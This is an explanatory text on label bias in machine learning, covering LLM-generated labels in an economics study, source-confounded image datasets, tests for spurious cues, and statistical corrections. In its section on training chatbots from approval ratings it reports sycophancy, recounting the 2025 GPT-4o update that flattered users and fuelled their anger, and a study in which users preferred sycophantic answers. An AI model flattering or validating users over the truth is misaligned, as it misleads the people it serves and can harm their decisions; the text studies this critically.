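Language models have made it cheap to label a million documents, and economists now use such labels in their analyses. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, examined how these labels can affect a result. A language model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, labeled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not remote. Farahat used the labels to estimate how much more remote jobs paid than similar on-site jobs, then compared this with an estimate based on employers' own entries for whether each job was remote.

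The coefficient for remote work was 0.150 with the employers' answers, which means about 16 per cent higher pay. It was 0.086, or about 9 per cent, with the language model's labels.

Researchers often check a model by reading a sample of the examples it flagged and counting how many are correct. That check would not have revealed the problem here. When this model marked a job as remote, the text of the posting confirmed it about 95 per cent of the time, but the model missed 2,637 (55 per cent) of the 4,787 jobs that employers said were remote.

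The model usually recognised a remote job if a short posting said so near the top. It tended to miss jobs that mentioned remote work only once, in the middle or at the end of a long description. Within groups of similar postings, it missed 45 per cent of the remote jobs with the shortest postings and 63 per cent of those with the longest. Better-paid jobs tend to have longer postings, so the remote jobs it missed paid about 8 per cent more than the ones it found. In the formula for proxy labels, s(x) therefore varied with the length of the posting.

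To find out which errors mattered, Farahat changed the labels in several ways and repeated the calculation.

| Labels | Coefficient | Extra pay for remote jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Employers' answers | 0.150 | 16% |
| Language model's labels | 0.086 | 9% |
| Same labels, with false positives corrected | 0.077 | 8% |
| Same labels, with misses corrected | 0.153 | 17% |
| Same number of misses, chosen at random | 0.128 | 14% |

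Correcting the misses removed almost all of the error, but correcting the false positives didn't help. For the last row, Farahat kept the number of misses in each group of similar postings the same but chose the missed remote jobs at random. This reduced the error from 0.064 to 0.022. About two thirds of the error therefore came from which jobs the model missed, and the rest came from how many it missed.

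Suppose, for example, that 90 on-site jobs pay $90,000 each, five remote jobs pay $100,000 and another five remote jobs pay $120,000. Remote jobs pay $20,000 more on average. Now suppose a model finds only five of the ten remote jobs and marks the rest as on-site. If it misses the five better-paid ones, the jobs it marks as remote average $100,000 and the other 95 average about $91,600, so the gap appears to be only $8,400. If it misses five at random, the gap appears to be about $18,900 on average.

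As in the two-area example, more data wouldn't reduce the bias. Labelling ten times as many postings would only cut the statistical uncertainty by about two thirds. Farahat drew 200 new samples of the original size from the data, and the 95 per cent confidence interval missed the true coefficient in all 200.

The employers' answers were also labels, and they contained errors. Of the postings that the language model seemed to have wrongly marked as remote, 86 per cent were remote according to their own text. From a check of a sample of postings, Farahat estimated the true coefficient at about 0.14, which still makes the estimate from the language model's labels nearly 40 per cent too low.

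These figures come from one dataset and one model, and misses don't always matter most. Farahat considers a case where 3 per cent of jobs are remote and a model misses half of them. If the model's errors are random, misses do more damage than false positives only when they are at least 33 times as common. But if the missed jobs pay more than the ones it finds, by half of the true remote premium, misses need to be only about 1.4 times as common. A researcher can't tell from an overall error rate which of these situations applies.

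Human annotators can make the same kind of error. In Farahat's check, seeing the salary seemed to influence a person's decision about whether a job was remote. The person's answers followed pay about three times as steeply as when the salary was hidden, though the evidence for this difference isn't conclusive.

### Approval as a label

People's judgements also help to train chatbots. Raters compare two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer, or users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. A second program, called a reward model, learns to predict these reactions, and developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. The labels record people's approval, although the target is an answer that is helpful and true.

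A common kind of reward model gives each answer a score r and sets the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Suppose a user makes a false claim, and 60 per cent of raters prefer an answer that agrees with it to one that politely corrects it. The reward model fits these choices best when it scores the agreeable answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. It has then learned the raters' preferences correctly. But a chatbot that always gave the highest-scoring answer would agree with the false claim every time, although 40 per cent of raters preferred the correction. Developers usually limit this effect by penalising the chatbot for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

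OpenAI had a problem of this kind with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, which it released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the new version was too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting such behaviour. It acknowledged that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers, but its account doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

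OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The user trial measured approval again, so it had the same weakness as a held-out test scored against biased labels. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the update.

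A controlled study gives more direct evidence that people reward agreement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared 11 AI models with people in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) and found that the models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more often. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Only some participants in the experiments received sycophantic answers.

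Those who received the sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the answers higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Personal conflicts rarely have one correct answer, so the experiments don't show how often people would prefer a false statement to a true one. But a developer who used these ratings as labels would train a chatbot to give the kind of answers that made participants less willing to repair the relationship.

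## How can one find out what a classifier has learned?

A classifier trained on ratings, police files or hospital bills can score well on held-out data without learning what its designers intended. Wu and Zhang's test with random labels checked only that their scoring was sound. Other tests come closer to showing what a classifier uses, and the easiest one can be done without the classifier.

### Count the labels from each source

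An investigator can start with a table of how many examples of each label came from each source. Bowyer and colleagues propose that nobody should publish a paper claiming to predict labels from images if this table shows that the labels correlate completely with their sources. The rule would have prevented publication of both criminality studies, as well as the kinship studies whose related faces came from the same photograph.

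The rule doesn't catch collections in which the overlap is large but incomplete. Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, examined a popular set of 7,216 brain scans, labelled with one of three kinds of tumour or with none. The set combines three earlier collections, and Asare worked out where each scan came from by matching it against the originals. Adding up the counts gives this table:

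| Source | No tumour | Tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Figshare | 0 | 2,120 |
| SARTAJ | 196 | 608 |
| Br35H | 1,620 | 183 |
| No match found | 0 | 2,489 |

SARTAJ and Br35H both contain scans with and without tumours, so the set passes the rule. But a program that labelled every Br35H scan healthy and every other scan a tumour would be right about 6,837 scans, or 95 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for one that labelled every scan a tumour. Calculating how well the source alone predicts the label is therefore useful even when the overlap is incomplete.

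Asare's matching also showed that 36 per cent of the test scans had a near-duplicate among the scans meant for training. Six networks scored between 94.5 and 95.6 per cent on the full test set, but only 90.3 to 91.7 per cent on the 773 scans with no such duplicate and no known patient in common with the training scans. Ten pairs of near-identical scans had different labels, so at least one label in each pair is probably wrong.

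A table can only include sources that somebody recorded or can reconstruct. In the autism study, a table by room and date would have shown something unusual, but a table by hospital would not, because all the photographs came from one hospital.

For researchers who still hope to find criminality in faces, Bowyer and colleagues suggest comparing identical twins, only one of whom has a criminal record, as an alternative to their pairs cropped from group photographs. Twins have nearly the same inborn features, so a program that picked out the right twin would probably be using something acquired later, which wouldn't support Lombroso's theory. Both twins' pictures would also have to come from the same kind of source, because otherwise the program could simply learn to tell a mugshot from a holiday picture.

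Even with a good design, researchers can keep adjusting a program until it happens to do well on the test pictures. Bowyer and colleagues suggest keeping those pictures hidden and limiting how many times anyone can submit a program for testing.

### Test on a new source

Testing a classifier on pictures from a new source can show whether it depends on traces of its original sources. Bowyer and colleagues' program, for example, flagged 63 per cent of the faces in a third collection. Asare tried this with 5,941 brain scans described as coming from a hospital in Bangladesh. Only 1,675 were left after Asare removed repeats and scans that nearly duplicated ones in the original set, so it is worth checking whether a new source overlaps with the original data.

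The six networks had scored within about one percentage point of each other on the original test set, but their scores on the new scans ranged from 77.6 to 95.0 per cent. MedSigLIP-448 did worst on the new scans, although its original score of 95.4 per cent was slightly higher than the 95.3 per cent of ViT-L/16, which did best. A developer with only the original scores couldn't have known which of the two would do better on the new scans.

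A fall in accuracy can have several causes, because the scanners, patients and labelling may all differ. To isolate the cause, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, added the giveaway themselves, in the form of a translucent watermark. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the collection. The watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dog photographs and 20 per cent of the cat photographs in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. They trained networks on each version and tested them on all three. The table shows the AUCs.

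| Trained on | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark equally common on both | Tested with no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark mostly on dogs | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Watermark equally common on both | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermark | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The networks that had learned to associate the watermark with dogs did best on test images with the same association and worst when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Removing the watermark lowered their AUC by less than half as much as making it equally common. Testing a classifier on data from a new source that lacks such a cue can therefore understate how much the classifier depends on it.

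Clark and colleagues found an even larger difference when they darkened half of their animal pictures and brightened half of their vehicle pictures. The AUC fell from 0.968 to 0.870 on pictures with normal brightness, and to 0.643 when dark and bright pictures were equally common in both classes.

Data from a new source can also contain the same giveaway as the original data. If dermatologists everywhere put rulers beside suspicious moles, a program that detects rulers will do well at a new clinic too.

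### Hide the part that should matter

If a classifier uses the lungs to detect disease, its accuracy should fall sharply when the lungs are removed from the image. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mask of truth* with 93,203 chest X-rays from the PadChest collection. They trained networks on five versions of the images: the full X-ray, two versions with the lungs blacked out, and two showing only the lungs. In each pair, one mask followed the outline of the lungs and the other was a rectangle.

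Networks trained and tested on X-rays masked in the same way did well, even when a rectangle hid the lungs. For pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.93. Networks trained on full X-rays did better on images with the lungs hidden than on images showing only the lungs.

Some of this is to be expected. The heart lies mostly outside the lung outlines, so a network can properly detect an enlarged heart without seeing the lungs, and fluid may show at the edges of the lungs. But when Sourget and colleagues enlarged the blacked-out area, the largest drop in accuracy for most conditions came only after that area covered most of the image. Signs at the edges of the lungs are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

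The same test gave a more reassuring result for glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Hiding the disc lowered the AUC from 0.68 for the full photograph to 0.58 or 0.44, depending on the shape of the mask. The AUC was highest, at 0.78, when the networks saw only the disc, cut out along its exact outline. It was 0.64 when they saw a rectangle containing the disc, so the outline itself may have helped by showing the disc's shape.

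The result also depends on which network the investigator tests. A network trained on full pictures may fail on a masked one just because the large blacked-out area is unlike anything in its training data. Training a new network on masked pictures avoids this, but the new network's success would show only that the rest of the picture contains enough information to predict the label, not that the original network used it.

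Hiding a region of an image can't show which cue a classifier uses if the region contains both the intended cue and a misleading one. In Wu and Zhang's photographs, a smile is part of the face, so blacking out the face would remove both the smile and any sign of criminality.

### Train on irrelevant information alone

An investigator can also train a model only on information that should be irrelevant and compare its score with the classifier's. In Hashemi and Hall's collection, a simple program that read only the original file format would have been right every time, outperforming their neural network.

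Sourget and colleagues built such a baseline from three facts about each chest X-ray: the patient's year of birth, the patient's sex, and whether the beam entered the body from the front or the back. Its AUC ranged from 0.60 for pneumonia to 0.77 for an enlarged heart. The networks given images with the lungs hidden beat this baseline, so the rest of the image contained useful information beyond these three facts.

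A good diagnostic program may properly use some of the information in a baseline, such as signs of age, because older people get more of some diseases. The direction of the beam is harder to justify, since it reflects how staff took the picture.

A high baseline is a reason to score the classifier within groups of cases that share the same irrelevant information. Zech and colleagues did this by scoring their pneumonia network separately on each hospital's X-rays, where knowing the hospital couldn't help. A low baseline is less informative because it covers only the irrelevant information that someone thought to include.

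### Look at a heat map

A heat map colours each part of a picture according to how much it seems to have influenced the classifier's answer. One common kind, the saliency map, measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Another, Grad-CAM, uses the signals in a late layer of the network to mark broader regions.

These maps can find an obvious giveaway. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network trained to tell cars from cats. Every training picture of a car had a white square, five pixels wide, in the top left corner, and no picture of a cat did. On test pictures with the square, the brightest point of the saliency map fell on it 96 per cent of the time, and Grad-CAM's always did. On pictures without the square, Grad-CAM still pointed to the empty corner 92 per cent of the time, but the saliency map did so only 56 per cent of the time.

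*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports a case in which Grad-CAM did not reveal the cause of a network's mistake. The network had learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch, so it often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep. The cause was the patch in the training pictures, which the test picture did not contain.

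A bigger problem is that heat maps can highlight something the classifier never learned to use. Clark and colleagues applied five heat-map methods (not including Grad-CAM) to their cat and dog networks. When a test picture had a watermark, the maps gave that area about twice the average importance, whether the watermark had been mostly on dogs in the training pictures, equally common on both animals, or absent.

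The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in the importance the maps assigned to the watermark's area. Whether the watermark had been mostly on dogs or equally common on cats and dogs during training explained only 2 to 3 per cent. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge-finding filter that does not use the network at all. Testing the same networks on the different versions of the collection had clearly distinguished them, with AUCs of 0.790 and 0.886 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

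This makes a highlighted watermark weak evidence by itself. An investigator should remove the watermark, or add it to pictures of the other class, and check whether the classifier's predictions change.

Heat maps also work poorly for giveaways that have no clear location. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) gives background texture and an overall colour tint as examples of cues that overlap and are hard to tell apart on a map. Some cues are invisible to people. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) cites work in which networks identified patients' race from medical images, although experts could see no sign of it. A bright patch over the mouth also doesn't show whether a network responded to the shape of the lips or to a smile.

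A single saliency map may also miss a spurious cue that the network uses regularly. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) therefore summarises maps from many pictures by the kind of object they highlight. The summaries revealed a dependence on spurious cues that had hardly affected accuracy.

When a heat map looks wrong, it can be hard to tell whether the problem is in the network or the map. Asare compared heat maps with tumour outlines drawn by experts on 165 scans from Figshare. The maps located the tumours poorly, although all six networks correctly classified more than 98 per cent of the test scans from that source. The networks may have used something other than the tumours, or they may have used the tumours and the maps failed to show it.

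### Why a biased label passes

All these tests are designed to detect source confounding and similar giveaways. A classifier trained on a biased label can pass them all, as the algorithm that predicted health costs shows. A table of costs by source would look normal if every patient's costs came from the same kind of insurance record. The predictions could hold up at a new insurer, where Black patients would probably also receive less care for the same illness. Hiding the diagnoses and past treatments would make the predictions worse, as it should, and a baseline built from file formats would predict costs poorly. A chart of the most important features would show illnesses, medicines and past costs, all sensible predictors of cost.

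The tests compare the classifier's answers with the label L or examine which features x it uses, and none of them involves the target Y. Data from a new source can expose a biased label only if someone there labelled the examples differently.

Ceccon and colleagues warn that label bias is likely to go unnoticed when the training and test data share it. They could measure its effect because they added the bias to the training labels themselves and left the test labels unchanged. In one experiment with US census data, they relabeled a fifth of the high-earning women in the training data as low earners. With the original labels, the share of high earners that the classifier correctly identified was 8 percentage points higher for men than for women. With the altered labels, the gap was 21 points.

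Ceccon and colleagues also propose a warning sign that doesn't require unbiased labels. It measures how much less well the classifier separates positive from negative cases in one group than in the other. In nearly every dataset, the measure rose as they changed more labels, though it hardly moved in one on reoffending. But they changed labels at random within the group, which makes that group's labels harder to predict. If a bias follows a consistent rule, like the annotator's mistakes with Pomeranians, a classifier can learn it perfectly. It would then separate the labels equally well in both groups, and the measure would be zero. Ceccon and colleagues also don't say how high the measure must be to cause concern, and they acknowledge that numbers alone may not distinguish bias from a real difference between groups.

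### Compare groups using a second measure

To find label bias, an investigator needs a measure of the target other than the training label, and has to compare that measure between groups at equal classifier scores.

 Comparing overall averages isn't enough, because one group may simply be sicker than the other. With R for the score and E for the average, there are two comparisons to make between groups A and B:

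- E[L | R, A] with E[L | R, B], the average label at each score;
- E[M | R, A] with E[M | R, B], the average of the second measure at each score.

If the labels differ between groups at equal scores, the classifier is predicting the label too high or too low for one group. If the labels match but a second measure of the target differs, the label probably stands for different amounts of the target in the two groups. Obermeyer and colleagues found this second pattern in their audit. At equal scores, costs were similar but Black patients had more chronic conditions.

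The second measure must not have the same errors as the label. Suppose that, at the same score, Black patients have five conditions on average and white patients have four. If doctors diagnose all of the white patients' conditions but only 80 per cent of the Black patients', the records will show four for each group and the gap will disappear.

The second measure doesn't have to cover everyone. If the number of conditions has a standard deviation of 3, testing 200 randomly chosen patients with similar scores from each group would measure the gap to within about 0.6 of a condition either way, which is enough to detect a gap of one condition. The patients must be chosen at random because those doctors have already decided to test may not be typical.

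This comparison detects bias only if it differs between the groups chosen. If a label misses a third of all illness in both groups, the averages will match at every score. Comparing M directly with L would reveal that error.

### AEquity

A good second measure can be expensive, so researchers have looked for warning signs in the data they already have. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method for this called AEquity. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each patient's record and tries to reconstruct it. The method trains the autoencoder on samples of increasing size from one group of patients with the same label, and plots the reconstruction error against the sample size. It uses the bend in the curve to estimate how many examples the network needs to learn the patterns in these patients' records. The base-2 logarithm of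 that estimate is called AEq.

The method then compares AEq between groups. If Black and white patients labelled "high risk" differ greatly in how hard they are to learn, the label may pick out different kinds of patient in each group. Among several possible labels, the method favours the one with the smallest difference.

The researchers tested AEquity on the health-cost data, using 1,024 patients, half Black and half white. When total cost defined high risk, the difference in AEq was 0.47, corresponding to a factor of about 1.4 in the number of examples needed. When the number of chronic conditions defined it, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.04 to 0.16, so the difference could have been zero. This agrees with the original audit, although models trained on the different labels had predicted those labels about equally well. Among low-risk patients, however,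 AEquity found significant differences for every label, including chronic conditions.

AEquity doesn't measure the target, so it can't show that a label is right. Two groups may differ in how hard they are to learn because their illnesses differ, and a label that is equally wrong for both may produce no difference. In a US health survey, the measured difference between Black and white participants was 1.00 when the label was death within one year and 0.60 when it was death within five. The researchers call the five-year label the least biased, but that doesn't make it a better label for a developer who wants to predict death within one year.

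The researchers acknowledge that AEquity can't identify the cause of a bias, and that anyone who finds a distorted label still needs better ones. They didn't look for label bias in their chest X-ray data because they lacked more reliable labels for comparison. The strongest evidence for AEquity comes from a dataset whose bias was already known, so the method is more useful for deciding which labels to investigate than for approving one.

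### What dataset makers should record

Many of these checks would be easier if datasets came with a record of how they were made. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) sets out 29 recommendations from STANDING Together, a project to which more than 350 people from 58 countries contributed.

One recommendation is that dataset makers state who decided which labels to include, what they called them and how they generated them. Makers should also point out labels with a high risk of bias, including those that depend on an individual's discretion, those with evidence of biased labelling in the past, and those based on proxies, such as medical cost as a stand-in for medical need. They should then describe anything they did to reduce the bias.

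Other recommendations would help expose source confounding. Makers should explain how they selected and combined data from different sources, and report any differences in how they collected data from different groups. Where possible, they should also name the devices and software used for each measurement. If every image had such a record, Asare might not have had to trace the origins of 7,216 brain scans by matching pictures.

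A dataset's makers can't foresee every target that later users will choose. Alderman and colleagues therefore ask users to report how their purpose differs from the one the dataset was made for, and what consequences that has. Their recommendations are voluntary unless a regulator or funder adopts them, and they don't require anyone to collect a second measure of the target.

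## Can a biased label be corrected?

When an audit finds a biased label, the best remedy is usually to train on a better one, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they replaced medical cost with illness. Leaving out certain features can also help. But a better label may not exist, or may cost too much to collect for every example, so statisticians have developed ways to correct for errors in the existing labels. Each method requires information from outside the training data, such as the error rates, a sample of correct answers, or an assumption about how the errors arise.

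### Known error rates

Suppose a label marks 90 per cent of true cases (s = 0.90) and wrongly marks 5 per cent of everyone else (f = 0.05). Out of 10,000 people, 100 have the condition, a true rate of 1 per cent. The label marks 90 of them and 495 of the other 9,900. The labelled rate is therefore 5.85 per cent, almost six times the true rate.

Rogan and Gladen published a correction for medical screening tests in 1978. It rearranges the formula for proxy labels:

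true rate = (observed rate − f) / (s − f).

In this example, the formula gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01, or 1 per cent. If s and f are the same for everyone, it also converts a classifier's score into an estimate of a person's true chance.

When cases are rare, the result depends heavily on f. Using 0.04 for f instead of 0.05 gives 2.15 per cent, more than twice the true rate. Using 0.06 gives about −0.2 per cent, which is impossible. A mistake about s matters much less. Using 0.80 for s instead of 0.90 gives 1.13 per cent.

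Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. They work at Pinterest, which uses a language model to label a daily sample of posts and estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks the rules. In their example, the true share is 0.1 per cent, and the model catches 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless content. The measured share is 0.19 per cent, and about half of what the model flags is harmless.

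People would have to review about 96,000 harmless posts to estimate such a small f to within 0.02 percentage points, and the corrected share would still be uncertain by more than a fifth. Dobi and colleagues therefore normally publish the uncorrected figure and monitor the error rates. They apply the correction when f reaches about a tenth of the measured share, or when the model's disagreement with human reviewers could be mistaken for a real trend.

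The correction also fails if the error rates vary and the researcher uses only an average. In the two-area example, police detected about 43 per cent of reoffending overall. Dividing both rearrest rates by 0.43 gives 42 per cent for A and 28 per cent for B, but the true rates are 30 and 40 per cent. The average is right, but A still wrongly ranks above B.

If developers know the labeling error rates for each group, they can build them into training. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) does this with a short logic program placed between the classifier and the labels. The classifier estimates p, the chance that a person's true label is positive. The program converts p to sp + f(1 − p), the chance that the recorded label is positive, where s and f are the rates at which true positives and true negatives in that person's group are labeled positive. Training compares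 this result with the recorded label. After training, the developers remove the program and use p directly.

One test of the correction used photographs of celebrities labelled for whether the mouth was slightly open. Another team had cleaned these labels, and the errors in the originals correlated with smiling, blurred pictures and high cheekbones. Training on the cleaned labels raised the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are right, by 10.18 per cent. The correction achieved part of that gain without training on the cleaned labels, and it worked much better when it allowed for all three characteristics than when it allowed for only one. In a separate simulation, small mistakes about the error rate did little harm.

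### A small sample of trustworthy labels

Researchers who don't know the error rates can have experts label a random sample of the examples. For an average, the correction is

corrected average = average of all the cheap labels + average of (expert label − cheap label) in the sample.

Suppose a language model marks 12 per cent of 10,000 posts as offensive. Experts read 500 of the posts, chosen at random, and mark 75 as offensive, whereas the model marked 60 of the same 500. The difference is 3 percentage points, so the corrected figure is 15 per cent.

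The experts' labels alone would also give 15 per cent, but with a larger margin of error. If the experts added 20 posts that the model had missed and rejected five that it had flagged, the margin would be about 1.9 percentage points either way with the correction and 3.1 without it. The margin shrinks as the model's labels get better, but the method works even if they are poor.

Egami and Shin (2026) review this family of methods in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*. The general version also works for other statistics, such as the pay gap between remote and on-site jobs that Farahat estimated. It allows some examples a higher chance of being checked than others, provided that the researchers set those chances themselves and weight each checked example accordingly.

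The method assumes that the experts are right and that the researchers controlled which posts the experts read, but it assumes nothing about the errors in the model's labels. If the experts read only posts that users had reported, the correction would reflect the model's errors on reported posts, which may differ from its errors on the rest. If the experts misread a dialect in the same way as the model, their labels would match the model's and the correction would not remove the bias.

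### Three or more unreliable labels

Sometimes no label is trustworthy, but several are available, for example from different language models. The obvious way to combine them is a majority vote, but Egami and Shin propose estimating each labeller's error rates from how often the labellers agree.

Three yes-or-no labels can form eight patterns. The shares of examples with each pattern add up to 1, so seven of them are independent. If the labellers make their mistakes independently, there are also seven unknowns: the true share of positive cases, and s and f for each labeller. With suitable labellers, the seven shares determine the seven unknowns. Two labellers would give only three independent shares for five unknowns.

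The patterns would look the same if "yes" and "no" changed places throughout, so the researcher also has to assume that at least one labeller says yes more often to true cases than to false ones.

Once the error rates are known, the method converts each label L into M = (L − f)/(s − f), which is the Rogan–Gladen correction applied to a single label. On average, M is 1 for true cases and 0 for false ones. With three labellers, the method combines the results as

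M₁M₂ + M₁M₃ + M₂M₃ − 2M₁M₂M₃.

This combination makes the answer less sensitive to mistakes in the estimated error rates. If each M averages 1.1 for true cases instead of 1, the combination averages 0.968, so three errors of 10 per cent produce a combined error of about 3 per cent.

The older form of this approach assumes that labellers make mistakes independently of one another among examples with the same true answer. That is unlikely for language models, since a long or ambiguous text may cause errors in all of them. Egami and Shin require independence only among examples with similar recorded features, such as length, difficulty and content. They advise choosing models from different families and varying the instructions. Researchers can also treat models from one family as a single labeller, so that mistakes within the family need not be independent.

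If the labellers share mistakes that the recorded features don't explain, the method can treat their agreement as evidence of the truth. For example, if three models all labelled every Pomeranian a cat, the method could not detect the error. Three labels provide only enough information to estimate the unknowns, with none left to test the assumption that the labellers' mistakes are independent. A fourth label gives fifteen numbers for nine unknowns, which leaves six possible checks, but passing them doesn't prove independence.

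The method worked almost perfectly in a simulation that was based on 12,973 political advertisements and designed to have independent errors. The researchers wanted to recover a coefficient of 1.314, the difference in tone between Facebook and television advertisements. A majority vote of three labels was off by 0.186 on average, and the new method by 0.002. A majority vote of 15 labels was still off by 0.085.

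A harder test, in which nobody could guarantee independence, used 1,412 real complaints to local governments in China. The question was whether officials were less likely to pass a complaint to their superiors if it accused prefecture-level officials of wrongdoing. Experts had labelled every complaint, so Egami and Shin could compare each method's answer with the one from all the expert labels.

| Labels used | Coefficient | Odds of passing the complaint up | 95% intervals containing the experts' answer |
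|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, all complaints | −1.039 | 65% lower | |
| One language model at a time | −1.869 to −0.388 | 85% to 32% lower | 15% to 57% |
| Language models and 500 expert labels | −1.279 | 72% lower | 98% |
| Three language models, corrected without experts | −0.844 | 57% lower | 86% |

The last column comes from 500 repetitions on resampled data. The three language models had similar accuracy, but a researcher who used only one could have found a very strong effect or a fairly weak one, depending on the model. Both corrections came much closer to the experts' answer. The correction that didn't use experts happened to come slightly closer in the main analysis, but its intervals contained the experts' answer less often than the 95 per cent they should have, which suggests that the models shared some mistakes.

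### Measurements that the bias doesn't touch

Another approach uses a measurement that depends on the target but not on whatever distorts the label. In *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026), Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues apply it to disaster losses in US counties. Reported damage depends partly on how well a county collects its data. Satellite images show changes in the land and don't depend on the county's paperwork. (The researchers call such measurements proxies, but unlike a proxy label, they aren't what the model learns to predict.)

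The method first trains a network to summarise the physical event from the satellite measurements and basic facts about the county, without using the reported losses. A second network takes that summary and the reported loss, and scores how distorted each county's report seems. The researchers then match each high-scoring county with low-scoring counties that have similar physical summaries. The average difference in reported losses between matched counties is the estimated bias.

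This works only if the satellite measurements are free of the reporting bias and capture the damage that matters. If floods ruin basements without changing anything visible from above, the method may treat real losses as exaggerated reports. The method also requires comparable counties with high and low distortion, and its basic form assumes that the bias adds the same amount wherever it occurs.

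Nobody knows the true losses, so Vishnubhatla and colleagues also tested the method by adding a known bias to data from a health-insurance experiment in Oregon. They used the logarithm of hospital spending as the outcome and five indicators of physical and mental health as the unbiased measurements.

| Bias added | Bias estimated |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 to 1.9 |
| 5 | 4.3 to 4.4 |
| 10 | 7.5 to 7.8 |

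They write that the method "accurately recovers" the bias, which overstates its accuracy. It underestimated the largest bias by about a quarter and overestimated the smallest by 70 to 90 per cent. If the logarithms are natural, even the smallest bias nearly triples the recorded spending, so the method's relative error was largest at the most realistic size. The disaster results are even harder to judge, because the text names floods as the disasters with the most distorted reports, but the caption of the corresponding chart names wildfires.

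### Patients whom nobody tested

Medical datasets often record untested patients as healthy, a form of selective labels. In *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, Chang and Wiens (2024) propose correcting these labels with expectation-maximisation, which alternates between guessing the missing labels and retraining the model on the guesses.

1. Train a model on the tested patients only, and use it to give every patient an estimated chance of illness, p.
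2. Train a second model to estimate each patient's chance of being tested, t, from their features and their group, such as race. This model then stays fixed.
3. Give every patient a provisional label, Q. For tested patients it is the test result, and for the others it is the current p.
4. Retrain the first model on all the patients, using the provisional labels and the estimated chances of testing.
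5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates settle.

In step 4, the model minimises

loss(Q, p) + Q × loss(L, p × t),

where L is the recorded label and the loss is log loss. The first part pulls p towards the provisional label. The second compares the recorded label with p × t, the chance that the patient is ill and also gets tested. For an untested patient L is 0, so the second part lowers p, and it does so more when t is high.

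For an untested patient with a provisional label of 0.4, the estimated risk p that minimises the loss is about 0.30 if similar patients have a 90 per cent chance of being tested, and about 0.39 if they have a 10 per cent chance. Patients whom doctors rarely test therefore move up in the ranking relative to those whom doctors usually test. Each repetition lowers the estimates for untested patients again, but fitting the model to tested patients with similar features limits the fall. Because the method deliberately lowers some estimates, it is better suited to ranking patients than to stating their exact risk.

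The method assumes that the tests are accurate and that patients with the same features are equally likely to be ill whether or not a doctor tested them. If doctors notice signs of illness that the records leave out, the tested patients will be sicker than their features suggest, and the model will overestimate illness in the others. The method also doesn't work for kinds of patients whom doctors never test.

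Chang and Wiens tested a method for correcting biased labels on the records of 5,301 hospital patients, about 90 per cent of whom had been tested for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They treated the recorded diagnoses as the true labels, then hid some of them by simulating biased testing. In their main comparison, the method had a median AUC of 0.620, compared with 0.593 for the best alternative and 0.633 for a model trained on the true labels. The method therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap between those two, although none of these models predicted sepsis well.

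In their fully simulated data, the simpler method of training only on tested patients did better, with a median AUC of 0.815, compared with 0.787 for expectation-maximisation and 0.657 for treating untested patients as healthy. But its results varied more. In the worst simulated setting its AUC was 0.623, while expectation-maximisation never fell below 0.768.

### Errors that differ between groups

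Other research sometimes shows how often a label misses true cases in each group. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* uses estimates that 29 per cent of Americans with diabetes but no health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16 per cent of those with insurance. If 10 per cent of each group had a diagnosis, the true rates would be about 14 per cent (0.10/0.71) for the uninsured and 12 per cent (0.10/0.84) for the insured.

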